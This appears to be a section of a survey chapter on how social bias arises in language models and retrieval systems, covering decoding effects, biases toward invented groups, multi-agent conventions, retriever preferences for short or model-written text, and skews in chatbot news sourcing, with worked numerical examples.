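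Thaler and colleagues found that an OLMo base model exaggerated the male skew of its training corpus. Decoding settings and prompt type together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share of the output. This is consistent with how little the four decoding settings would change the probabilities. One was T = 1, which leaves them unchanged. Two others discarded only unlikely words, so they would usually have kept both pronouns. The fourth, T = 0.7, would raise a 70% probability to 77%, a small change compared with the differences between occupations. Thaler and colleagues did not test T = 0.5 or greedy decoding.

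Their result rules out decoding as the main explanation, because the exaggeration appeared under every decoding setting. Their method of counting texts may account for part of it. The prompts may also matter, since "On a typical day, the plumber" might evoke text with a higher share of men than the corpus as a whole. And a model trained on little text about an occupation has to rely partly on the rest of the corpus. If women are 40% of the people in the few sentences about an occupation and 20% in the rest of the corpus, a model that gives the two figures equal weight will arrive at 30%. This weighting is inductive bias, although both figures come from the data.

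*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives a more general account, mode collapse, in which generative models keep the dominant patterns in their data and lose the rarer ones. This describes amplification well but does not identify which part of training or generation causes the loss.

Other measurements confirm that temperature has no uniform effect on bias. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that the proportions of patients that four chatbots labelled male or female changed little across temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. In cardiology and urology, all four labelled every patient male at T = 0.5, so the skew could not get any larger. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no single temperature that minimised bias in every model, and in one model lower temperatures reduced it. This could happen if that model's most likely answer is the unbiased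 one, since a low temperature favours the most likely answer. A skew can also be present before decoding. In the four base models examined in *Guilt by Association* (2026), concepts linked with women or men shifted the probabilities of the first token in the matching direction.

Averages can also hide the effect. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations. Greedy decoding raised the share of female protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But suppose a model writes about women 90% of the time in eight occupations and 20% of the time in two others, for an average of 76%. If greedy decoding pushes the eight to 100% and the two to zero, the average rises only to 80%, even though no occupation has both male and female protagonists any longer.

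Che and colleagues found much clearer evidence in diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One of these models, LLaDA, assigned a 66% probability to a manager in a story being a woman, but with its default settings it wrote about a female manager in only 21% of stories.

Part of the distortion comes from the order in which LLaDA fills blanks. It predicts a word for every blank and keeps the predictions with the highest probabilities, so it discards an unlikely pronoun more often than a likely one. Che and colleagues estimate that this multiplies the odds of the more likely option by about 2.3, which would lower the probability of the less likely option from 40% to 22%.

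The order in which LLaDA fills in words adds a second distortion, because it often fills in surrounding words that lean male before the pronoun. In stories where its probabilities for the protagonist's gender were close to even, men were 55% of protagonists when it filled one blank per step and 80% when it filled four. Che and colleagues largely removed both effects, without changing the training data or the weights, by choosing the protagonist's gender first, in proportion to the model's probabilities.

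### Biases about invented groups

To test the first premise, researchers need groups that the training text contains nothing about. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used people from four invented villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each model played a hiring consultant in an imaginary city where these people lived. In each of 40 rounds, the model received a vacancy and chose between four applicants, one from each village. It then received feedback on whether the chosen applicant had suited the job, and earned a point if so. The vacancies covered 20 jobs of four kinds, from lawyer to dishwasher. Applicants from every village had the same chance of success, 90% in the main version.

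Wu and colleagues tested 14 models released up to 2025, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and several versions of Gemini, Llama and Qwen. The models tended to assign each kind of job to particular villages. On a stratification index, the models scored 1.39, human participants 0.84 and random assignment 0.25. Random assignment scores above zero because 40 hires rarely spread out evenly. Newer and larger models stratified more.

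A simpler case with two groups, A and B, shows how this can happen. A consultant hiring lawyers always picks from the group with the higher estimated success rate, staying with the current group if there is a tie. At first the consultant assumes each group has already produced one success and one failure, so both estimates are 50%. The first lawyer happens to come from group A and does well. The estimate for A rises to 67%, while the estimate for B stays at 50% because nobody has tried B, so the consultant picks A again.

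The consultant will switch to B only if A's failures ever outnumber its successes. When 90% of hires succeed, the probability before the first hire that this will ever happen is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. In the other 89% of cases, the group tried first keeps the job permanently. If the first dishwasher comes from group B, the city ends up with lawyers from A and dishwashers from B, although the groups are equally able.

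The consultant loses no points by this, since applicants from B would have done equally well, but it harms people from B who want to be lawyers. The hiring record will also appear to justify the pattern, because every successful lawyer in it comes from A. An audit that averaged over many such cities would find no gap, since the pattern would, by chance, favour A in some and B in others.

The example also explains why more frequent failure reduces stratification. If only 10% of hires succeed, the first lawyer will probably fail, and the consultant will try the other group. At a 10% success rate, GPT-4o's assignments were close to random. When Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o's own estimates of a realistic success rate for each job, which ranged from 6% to 87%, the model's stratification returned to 0.82, or 0.60 if it reasoned before answering.

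Information about individuals also lowered the index. In a similar task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered it by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Most models evidently relied less on group membership when they had a more relevant way to explain success and failure. The index for Gemini and Claude, however, remained at around 0.6.

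Asking the models to be fair reduced stratification much less than offering them a bonus for exploring. The bonus that worked was 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same village already hired for that kind of job. In the two-group example, after A's first success, A would have a value of 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.17 and B would have a value of 0.50 + 1 = 1.50, so the consultant would try B next. With this bonus, almost all the models except Gemini stratified less than random assignment, and less than people who had been offered the same bonus.

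This shows that the models could spread jobs evenly when their instructions rewarded it. The bonus is a limited remedy, however, because it rewards nearly the same thing that the index measures. Wu and colleagues add that where groups do differ in success, for example because of education, the bonus can lower the number of good hires. The bias also depends on feedback. A recruiter's assistant that assesses every vacancy afresh cannot build on early successes, but one that records which hires worked out may develop the same bias.

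### Biases among interacting agents

The feedback can also come from other models. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, simulated a workplace of AI agents with numbers instead of names. The agents received random tasks, succeeded 80% of the time whatever the task, talked to one another and then judged who suited which job. Within a single run, they strongly linked particular agents with particular jobs, but across all runs the links were spread almost evenly, so the agents had not started with a shared view that, say, agent 3 should be the manager.

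The average on Guo and Xu's index of role stereotyping rose from about 0.7 to about 0.9 when another agent acted as the boss and assigned the tasks. Some workers stand out by chance in any short run, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone. The judgements that Guo and Xu call stereotypes are about individuals. They would become group stereotypes only if agents applied them to others of the same kind.

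Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied a simpler preference. Populations of 24 agents met in random pairs, and each agent chose one of ten letters. A pair scored points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. With all four models tested, the whole population still settled on one letter.

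Some letters won far more often than others, even with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2, whose agents showed no significant preference in their first choice. Position bias cannot explain this, because Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every meeting. Repeated meetings might have amplified a preference too small to detect, but some winning letters had been relatively unpopular first choices. The agents must therefore have responded differently to success or failure depending on the letter.

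A preference for a letter is harmless, but if a firm's assistant consists of several cooperating agents, testing each agent alone may miss a bias that develops when they work together.

### Preference for text written by models

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that language models do not merely mirror their training data. As evidence, they cite a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues in which models favoured text written by language models over text written by people. Marin-Llobet and colleagues consider this preference unlikely to come from training data. They also cite work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models rated their own writing above that of other models, although human judges found the texts equally good.

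A model's preference for model-written text matters in hiring, because an assistant could favour applicants who had a chatbot write their cover letters. If one group uses chatbots more than another, the preference creates a disparity between them. But it is doubtful that the preference is independent of the training data. Web text now includes a good deal of model-written prose, and the people who rate answers in post-training may reward the same polished style. A model also gives high probability to the kind of text it would write itself, and may treat familiar wording as a sign of quality. In that case, the preference would come from both the data and the training objective.

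Marin-Llobet and colleagues also write that many biases seem to grow with each generation of models. The results on invented groups fit this, but in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's later models treated names more neutrally.

### Could the habit itself come from text?

Training data could still explain the result of the village experiment. The training text contains nothing about the people of Tufa, but it contains many stories of people who find something that works and stick to it. A model could have learned this habit from text and applied it to new groups. The human participants stratified too, so people do have the habit, and a model could copy it from what they write.

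Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, provide evidence that models copy reported behaviour even when it gives them no reason to. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that were worth the same. In one version, people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests they liked Tenits. The models then chose between a lottery, which paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability, and a fixed sum in one currency. They tended to accept the fixed sum more readily when it was in the currency people liked. When following the human preference didn't reduce their expected winnings, 37.5% of the simulated agents followed it, and 17% did so when it halved those winnings.

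A second experiment reversed the amounts, so that in the report people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone indifferent between the currencies would choose the same, because 12 is more than 11. The choice therefore gave no evidence of a preference for either currency, but the models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this faulty mimicry.

The quality of the evidence had equally little effect on the models. After being given a description of an experiment in which people avoided losses, they became more loss-averse by about the same amount whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

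Calling the behaviour a bias did not stop GPT-4o from copying it either. Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains when it had read nothing on the subject, and 1.79 times after reading the abstract of a scientific paper that reported strong loss aversion in people. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, which is close to telling it to imitate.

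These experiments partly support the engineer, since reports of human behaviour clearly influenced the models. But they also show how a model can acquire a preference that its text does not contain. For instance, a corpus might report that a firm hired 28 men and 26 women without implying that men did the job better, and a model's output might still imply it. Yechiam and Tarabeih put their reports in the prompt, so whether the same error occurs during training remains to be tested.

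The two-group example also limits the engineer's reply. Its consultant follows a simple rule for earning points and has learned nothing from text, yet it reserves jobs for one group in most cases. Language models may have learned this pattern from text, but it can arise without text.

### Joint causes

Whether a bias is "absent from the data" depends on what one expects to find there. A stereotype about Tufa lawyers is certainly absent, because Wu and colleagues invented the village. When a model amplifies a skew, the data contains a smaller skew in the same direction. It is almost impossible to show that a general habit, such as staying with the first thing that works, is absent, because a web-sized corpus contains examples of nearly every human habit.

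Researchers can often say only that they have not found the pattern in the data they examined, as with OLMo 3's shift towards female characters in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*.

Even a complete search of the data would not settle how much of a disparity is due to the data and how much to the learner. For example, the ten past hiring decisions fitted both a certificate rule and a work-history rule. The table gives the resulting gap between men and women for two learners, before and after the firm adds one past decision to shortlist someone with a certificate and a career break.

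| Training data | Learner that prefers the certificate rule | Learner that prefers the history rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten original decisions | No gap | 20 percentage points |
| One decision added | No gap | No gap |

Changing either the data or the learner removes all 20 points, so it makes no sense to ask how many of them the data caused. The same is true of anything a model learns, since learning always requires both data and a preference among generalisations. In such a table, LeCun's Senegal example changes the row, which is the data, and Hooker's design choices change the column, which is the learner. The firm can repair its assistant either way, but adding the missing decision to the data is probably cheaper than redesigning the learner.

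## Retrieval bias: which documents are found

The engineer who runs the search software at the recruiter's firm suspects that the shortlist is skewed before the language model processes any applications. If the firm stores 1,000 applications and the search passes 50 to the model, the other 950 are already excluded. Retrieval bias can come from which documents the index contains, how software splits and encodes them, or how the retriever ranks them.

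*Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval Systems* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes bias as a mismatch between the results a system returns and a target, and calls it unfairness when the target depends on social values instead of facts. For the recruiter, a factual target might be the 50 best-qualified applicants. A target based on values might be that equally qualified people from each group have the same chance of reaching the model. A search that loses good applicants from every group at the same rate misses the factual target but meets the one based on values.

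### How a search handles one query

A search index can leave people out before anyone types a query. An application sent as a scanned image has no searchable text unless software converts it. If older applicants send more scans, searches at a firm without that software will miss more of their applications.

Next, many systems split long documents into passages and index each one separately. A passage from the third page of an application may mention a distinction without naming the certificate it belongs to. Some embedders also process only the beginning of a text. Suppose the limit is 500 tokens, and the same application takes 1,000 tokens in English and 5,000 in Odia, which is roughly the ratio with the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The embedder would process half of the English version but only a tenth of the Odia one.

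Ranking depends on the kind of search. Suppose the recruiter types "bookkeeper payroll experience". A word-matching search looks for those words and gives rare ones more weight. In a simple version, the weight is the natural logarithm of the number of applications divided by the number that contain the word. If 50 of the 1,000 applications contain "bookkeeper", 100 contain "payroll" and 800 contain "experience", the weights are 3.00, 2.30 and 0.22. An application's score is the sum of the weights of the query words it contains.

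An embedding search compares meanings instead. The embedder computes the applications' vectors in advance and the query's vector when the recruiter types the query. The retriever multiplies each application's vector by the query's vector, number by number, then adds up the products and sorts the applications by the total. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, but this example uses only two, one for accounting and one for cooking. The query vector is (0.9, 0.1), and the application vectors below are (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

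| Text of the application | Word-matching score | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| "Bookkeeper with payroll experience" | 5.52 | 0.82 |
| "Kept the accounts and paid the wages" | 0 | 0.73 |
| "Pastry chef with hotel experience" | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The word-matching search ranks the pastry chef above someone who has done the job but describes it in other words. The embedding search gets the order right, which helps applicants who don't know the trade's usual vocabulary.

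Word-matching systems commonly use a formula called BM25, which also adjusts each weight for the number of times the word occurs, f, and for the document's length as a multiple of the average, L. With typical settings, the adjusted weight is:

weight × 2.2f / [f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75L)]

If a search word appears once in a document of average length, its weight is unchanged. A second mention raises the weight by 37.5%, while doubling the document's length instead cuts it by 29%. Word-matching search therefore favours short documents and repeated words by design, and an engineer can calculate the size of this preference from the formula and adjust it. Embedding search has similar preferences, but researchers have to find them by experiment.

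### Four preferences of embedding retrievers

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) looked for these preferences using pairs of documents that differed in one respect. They started from Wikipedia articles in which people had marked individual facts, such as the town twinned with Leonessa in Italy, and turned each fact into a question. Because they knew which sentence contained the answer, they could move that sentence, isolate it or surround it with other text. Each test used 250 questions, each with one pair of documents that both contained the answer.

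For each pair, they subtracted the retriever's score for the plain document from its score for the document with the suspected advantage. They then calculated the t-statistic:

t = average difference / standard error of that average

With 250 pairs, a t above 1.97 is unlikely to be due to chance. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tests on six retrievers, using 200 pairs per test. The last column gives the average size of t across the six retrievers. The literal match figure is calculated from the other three and the overall average of 8.72.

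| Preference | Favoured document | Comparison document | Average t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | The answer sentence alone | The same sentence followed by the rest of the article | 15.6 |
| Literal match | Names the subject in the same form as the question | Uses another form of the name | 8.9 |
| Early evidence | Answer sentence at the start | Answer sentence at the end | 5.3 |
| Repeated names | Two further sentences repeat the subject's name | Two further sentences do not | 5.2 |

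Because t grows with the number of pairs, it does not directly measure the size of a preference. Dividing t by the square root of 200 gives the average difference, measured in standard deviations, which is about 1.1 for brevity and 0.4 for repeated names.

The preference for brevity probably arises because the embedder compresses a whole passage into one vector. Suppose a sentence about bookkeeping has the vector (1, 0), a sentence about anything else has (0, 1), and the embedder averages them. An application consisting of one bookkeeping sentence scores 1 against the query (1, 0). Adding three sentences about other work lowers the score to 0.25, even though the applicant's bookkeeping ability is the same.

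One version of the retriever Contriever averages its token vectors, which gives every position the same weight, yet it showed one of the strongest preferences for early evidence. The preference must therefore arise before the averaging, while the network computes those vectors. Fayyaz and colleagues cite work by Coelho and colleagues that traced the preference to the embedder's pretraining and found that fine-tuning on MS MARCO made it worse. MS MARCO is a large collection of search questions and relevant passages that developers commonly use to train retrievers.

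Because retrievers prefer literal matches, a search for "Gomez" may miss "Gomes". Names from other writing systems often have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so a recruiter who searches by the name of an applicant or former employer will miss some people more often than others.

Fayyaz and colleagues also combined the preferences in a deliberately hard test. In each of 250 pairs, one document repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence about the subject, but did not contain the answer. The other contained the answer in the middle of eight sentences about something else. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs. This is a worst case, since few real documents mix topics this way. A reader might also hesitate over a document about a video game that consists mostly of sentences about a Nigerian town.

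Their examination of 60 ordinary search failures is a better guide to which preferences matter in practice. A long document was a factor in 55% of the failures, a different form of a name in 18%, and early evidence in only 3%. The sample is small, but the preference for short documents was also the biggest problem in the paired tests.

### Rewriting the query

Many systems have a language model rewrite the user's query before the search. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this reduces the four preferences. In the simplest method, the model rephrases the query. In another, HyDE, it writes an imaginary passage that answers the query, and the retriever searches for documents similar to that passage. A third, Query2Doc, adds such a passage to the original query.

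Simple rephrasing appeared to work best. It lowered the average t from 8.72 to 4.02, and the number of combinations of retriever and preference with a significant effect fell from 21 to 13 out of 24. HyDE lowered the average only to 6.95 and Query2Doc to 6.15.

But t can fall without any change in the average advantage. If short documents score 2 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 10, then t for 200 pairs is 2.83. If rephrasing adds noise that doubles the standard deviation, t falls to 1.41 and the same 2-point advantage is no longer statistically significant. Goyal and colleagues think that something like this happened. They found that, after rephrasing, the correlation between retrieval scores and the position of the answer had grown by 373%, and the correlation between retrieval scores and repetition by 112%. Both correlations had been low before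 rephrasing, at 0.11 and 0.21. They also mix different questions and documents, so they are less well controlled than the paired comparisons.

The results on the hard test support their interpretation. Rephrasing left one retriever's accuracy at 0% and a second's at 0.8%, and it raised a third's only from 2.0% to 3.6%. HyDE raised the third retriever's accuracy to 20%, but the other two stayed at 4% or below.

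The best result, 26%, came from a version of HyDE in which the researchers first trained the language model on the article behind each pair of documents. A recruiter could not do this, because they would need to know which application they were looking for before they searched.

If the differences in the example follow a normal distribution, noise does reduce the share of pairs in which the short document ranks higher, from about 58% before rephrasing to 54% afterwards. The bias shrinks only because the ranking is more random, which is a poor solution for a firm that wants the best applicants.

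Rewriting a query also cannot change the document vectors, because the embedder computes them before anyone searches. Goyal and colleagues therefore expect rewriting to help more with literal matching, which depends on the wording of both query and document, than with early evidence, which seems to be fixed in the document's vector. Query2Doc more than halved the average t for two retrievers but nearly doubled it for another, so a firm would have to test its own retriever.

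### When a neutral preference disadvantages a group

Each of the four preferences can produce a disparity between groups that write differently, even though none refers to gender, ethnicity or nationality. Suppose 200 equally qualified people apply, 100 from each of two groups, and one group conventionally writes longer, more detailed CVs. If the longer CVs score half a standard deviation lower on average and the search selects the top 50, about 33 will come from the group with shorter CVs and 17 from the other.

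Wording can have the same effect. An American employer might ask for experience in "accounts payable", while someone who did the same job in Britain writes "purchase ledger". An embedder should treat the phrases as near-equivalents, but one biased towards literal matches would rank the British applicant lower. The same bias helps applicants who copy phrases from the advertisement, and those with a careers adviser are more likely to know that copying helps.

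Neither Fayyaz and colleagues nor Goyal and colleagues measured these possible consequences. Their documents were encyclopedia passages, and they did not compare groups of people. Goyal and colleagues raise a related concern, that the preference for brevity may put thorough sources at a disadvantage. Wilson and Caliskan did find a disparity between groups in their résumé-search experiment, but they tested names, so their result does not show what effect length or wording would have.

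Other findings make an effect plausible. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) cites work by Cao in which retrievers favoured formal writing, and a study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues in which retrievers' vectors contained information about gender. To measure the effect of length directly, a firm could shorten the longer CVs without removing any qualifications, run the search again and count how many more of those applicants reach the top 50.

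### Retrievers and text written by models

Several studies have found that embedding retrievers rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning, an effect called source bias. Researchers disagree about its cause. The bias would help applicants who write their applications with chatbots, even if the model that generates answers from the retrieved documents did not favor such text.

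*Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that retrievers give higher scores to predictable text. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a language model gives high probabilities to the words that occur. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Language models tend to write text with low perplexity because they choose likely words.

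Wang and colleagues had a Llama 2 model rewrite documents at different temperatures to vary their perplexity without changing their meaning. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and a retriever called ANCE gave that text higher scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three collections they tested.

They then used two-stage least squares to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on the retriever's score. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second estimates how the score changes with that predicted perplexity. The effect was in the expected direction in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, and was significant in ten of those. In the remaining two, it was in the opposite direction and not significant.

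This method assumes that the kind of author affects a text's score only through perplexity, which is probably false. Since there are only two kinds of author, the estimate is essentially the gap in score between human and model-written text, divided by the gap in perplexity. It therefore includes the effects of any other differences between the two kinds of text, such as length. In two collections of Llama 2 rewrites that Xion and Nejdl used, the rewrites were about 5% and 13% shorter than the originals, and retrievers favour short documents. The temperature experiment is better evidence, although temperature also affects word choice.

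Wang and colleagues consider the preference inherent in retrievers built on pretrained language models. Xion and Nejdl trace it to fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a retriever to match questions with relevant passages. Earlier studies had tested retrievers only after fine-tuning, and the four retrievers that Xion and Nejdl retested had all been fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

They put the human and model-written versions of every document in one collection and scored the ranking separately for each kind. For the first result, the score is based on the number of queries for which the right human document came first, H, and the number for which its model-written version did, M:

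score = 100 × (H − M) / [(H + M)/2]

Positive scores indicate a bias towards human text. The published formula divides by H + M, which would halve every figure, but the published results match the version given here.

On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, Contriever before fine-tuning ranked the human-written version first for 83 of 300 queries and the model-written version first for 68. The score is 100 × 15/75.5, or +19.9. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, the counts were 72 and 93, for a score of −25.5. The table adds results for NQ320K, a collection of general questions, and for fine-tuning on each collection's own documents.

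| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Fine-tuned on MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the collection's human text | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the model-written version | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The large SciFact differences in the first two rows rest on few queries. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used on callbacks, gives 1.3 for the split of 83 to 68 and 2.4 for 72 to 93, both below the significance threshold of 3.84. NQ320K has 7,830 test queries, and the test gives about 27 there before fine-tuning and 58 after. The reversal is therefore real for Contriever, and NQ320K is better evidence for it than SciFact.

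The shift towards model-written text after fine-tuning on MS MARCO is less general than Xion and Nejdl suggest. They fine-tuned three other retrievers, and across all four retrievers and both collections, seven of the eight scores ended up favouring model-written text. But three of the eight had moved towards human text, from below −90 to −37.7, −5.3 and +7.4, where a positive score favours human text. Fine-tuning also made some retrievers much worse at finding the right documents. One ranked the right human document first for 65 SciFact queries before fine-tuning and for only nine afterwards, so its preference after fine-tuning is weak evidence about a working search system.

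Training a retriever on model-written documents could plainly lead it to prefer them. The same preference is harder to explain in a retriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, because people wrote its text. The retriever may learn to reward some feature of the human passages that model-written text has more of. In that case, the feature comes from the data, and the retriever's inductive bias leads it to rely on that feature when it ranks new documents.

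Xion and Nejdl tested whether predictability could be the feature. They added a word-predicting component to the fine-tuned retriever and used the combination to measure each document's perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. If the retriever favors predictable text, the version with lower perplexity should usually score higher. For Contriever on SciFact, it did so in 42.2% of pairs, and in 46.1% after fine-tuning on MS MARCO, compared with 50% expected by chance.

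This counts against predictability as the explanation for Contriever but does not refute Wang and colleagues more generally, because their own estimates for Contriever were close to zero and their strongest effects came from other retrievers, such as one based on the language model RoBERTa. The measurement may also be poor, because the added component came from a pretrained model and might not work well with a network that fine-tuning has changed. Both accounts could be right about some retrievers, if fine-tuning teaches them to reward predictable text. The evidence that training can reverse the preference is stronger than the evidence that any one feature causes it.

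### Live web search

An assistant that searches the web relies on an index that its developers do not fully control. If it is asked to check a former employer, a Peruvian company, and returns mostly American pages, there may be few Peruvian pages about the company, or the system may have left them out. To find out which, an evaluator needs to compare the search results, at a minimum, with the relevant pages on the web and with the sources the assistant uses.

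Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, compared the news outlets returned by three search engines and four language models with web search. They turned each of 1,901 news events in nine countries from April and May 2025 into a question, then varied the question's language and the user's apparent location, which produced 49,207 requests. When the user appeared to be in the event's country and asked in its main language, 41.3% of the outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. All four language models returned a smaller domestic share, from 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o mini to 11.6 for Perplexity's Sonar.

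The questions were the same, so the state of the web alone cannot explain the difference. The extra skew must come from how these systems search for and select documents, though not necessarily from the language model. A chatbot may use a different search engine from the three in the study, and those three differed by more than 20 points in Peru. All three models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3) are dated, so the exact gaps may no longer hold.

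Results for other users were mixed. For English-speaking tourists, GPT-4o mini returned 5.9 points more domestic news than the search engines did, and Grok 3 returned 7.6 points less.

Kerche and colleagues also measured how often a system returned to the same outlets. They calculated the probability that an outlet picked at random from one response would match an outlet picked from another, and took the inverse. If one pair in 20 matches, the system has 20 "effective" outlets. For local users asking about events in one country, GPT-4o mini had 16 and Perplexity 18, compared with 24 for Google, 45 for Yahoo and 54 for Bing. But Claude had 29 and Grok 42, so switching from Google to either of these could widen a user's range of sources.

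The 41.3% figure is harder to interpret, because no one knows what share of the relevant pages on the web was domestic. Some events, such as a US court case about Venezuelan migrants, attract foreign coverage. Even so, the domestic share tended to be higher in countries with more registered websites. Kerche and colleagues cite figures showing that more than 78% of the world's web domains are registered in the United States and Europe. Much of the skew in search results may therefore come from an imbalance in the web itself, which changing a chatbot would not correct.

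Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, examined a similar problem across languages. For each of six BBC news services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), they wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's articles, on 14 days in February 2026. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions. Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other languages.

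English Wikipedia was the most cited source overall, although five of the six services publish in other languages. It was also cited more than any Hindi news outlet for Hindi questions, though it received only 3.1% of those citations. In one case, the BBC's Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, and a chatbot answered from English sources that put it at 10% to 12%. This counts as an error in the study because the BBC article is the standard, even if the other figure was correct for a different year or definition.

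English sources alone cannot explain the low accuracy in Hindi, because English Wikipedia was also among the three most cited sources for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, and accuracy in those languages was almost as high as in English. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that search engines index Hindi pages less well. The Hindi service also published more local news, which the chatbots handled badly in every language, but a gap in accuracy remained when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. All the requests came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed English pages up the rankings.

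They attribute 71.5% of the 1,497 errors to retrieval. In 38.8% of all errors, the chatbot found nothing sufficiently relevant, and in 32.7% it used a source on the right subject that gave different details. The chatbot writes the search query and chooses among the results, so the search engine may not be to blame for all of these errors.

The audit also gives a clear example of bias in the index. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC forbids some AI companies from collecting its pages with software, and companies that comply cannot easily cite them. The gap may therefore reflect law and company policy more than how well each system ranks news.

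The sources cited also differ between companies when real users ask the questions. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from about 24,000 conversations with 12 models. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The 20 most cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% from Google's and 28.5% from Perplexity's. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

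Left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of each company's news citations, and right-leaning outlets received between 0.3% and 1.2%. Most of the rest went to centrist outlets. The labels are based on whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter shared an outlet's articles more, so they describe its US audience and only indirectly its content.

Yang found that differences between the companies persisted after controlling for the topic and purpose of the question, which suggests that the systems, not just the questions, contribute to the differences. Yang does not claim to identify the cause. The study had no list of the pages each system could have cited, so it cannot separate a leaning in the available coverage from a leaning in how the systems selected from it.

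Outside researchers may soon get closer to an answer. In August 2026, the European Union designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under its Digital Services Act. As Kerche and colleagues note, OpenAI must now assess the risks of how ChatGPT finds and selects sources, and approved researchers can request data from the company to study those risks.

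## From retrieved documents to the answer

A skewed set of documents does not always produce a skewed answer, because the generator may follow the documents or rely on what it learned in training. Documents can also prompt it to answer a question it would otherwise have left open.

### Stereotypes in the collection

Zhang and colleagues tested this with 64,142 single-sentence documents from nine datasets built to study bias. The sentences come in pairs, in which one states a stereotype, such as that women can't drive, and the other reverses it. The pairs gave them a stereotyped collection, a reversed collection and a mixed one. For each BBQ question, the system retrieved ten documents and passed them to one of 16 generators.

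On ambiguous gender questions, where "unknown" is the correct answer, the stereotyped collection raised the bias score of all 16 models. For ten of them, the rise clearly exceeded the margins of error. On a scale from −100 to 100, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct went from −0.45 to 12.21, and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini went from 2.12 to 9.67. The scores rose even though the prompt called the documents "social impressions", warned that they might contain stereotypes and told the model to focus on the question.

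Zhang and colleagues write that the reversed collection lowered the score in every model, but their results show a small rise in three, including these two. The share of "unknown" answers helps explain why. If all the remaining answers name one of the two people, we can use that share and the score (the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped answers) to calculate both percentages.

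| Model and documents | "Unknown" | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, none | 98.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% | −0.45 |
| Stereotyped | 86.2% | 13.0% | 0.8% | 12.21 |
| Mixed | 89.4% | 8.2% | 2.4% | 5.80 |
| Reversed | 84.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 0.79 |
| o4-mini, none | 95.9% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 2.12 |
| Stereotyped | 86.5% | 11.6% | 1.9% | 9.67 |
| Mixed | 86.0% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 7.24 |
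| Reversed | 80.3% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 4.81 |

With reversed documents, Qwen gave about nine times as many wrong answers as with no documents. These answers were split almost evenly between the two sides, so the score hardly changed. Documents therefore affect both whether a model names someone and whom it names.

Retrieving a smaller share of stereotyped documents does not always lead to a lower score. BM25, a word-matching method, returned the lowest share from the mixed collection, 46%, but produced the highest score in GPT-3.5, 17.41. Contriever returned 59% and produced a score of 9.77. The model may have treated sentences that repeat the question's words as more relevant.

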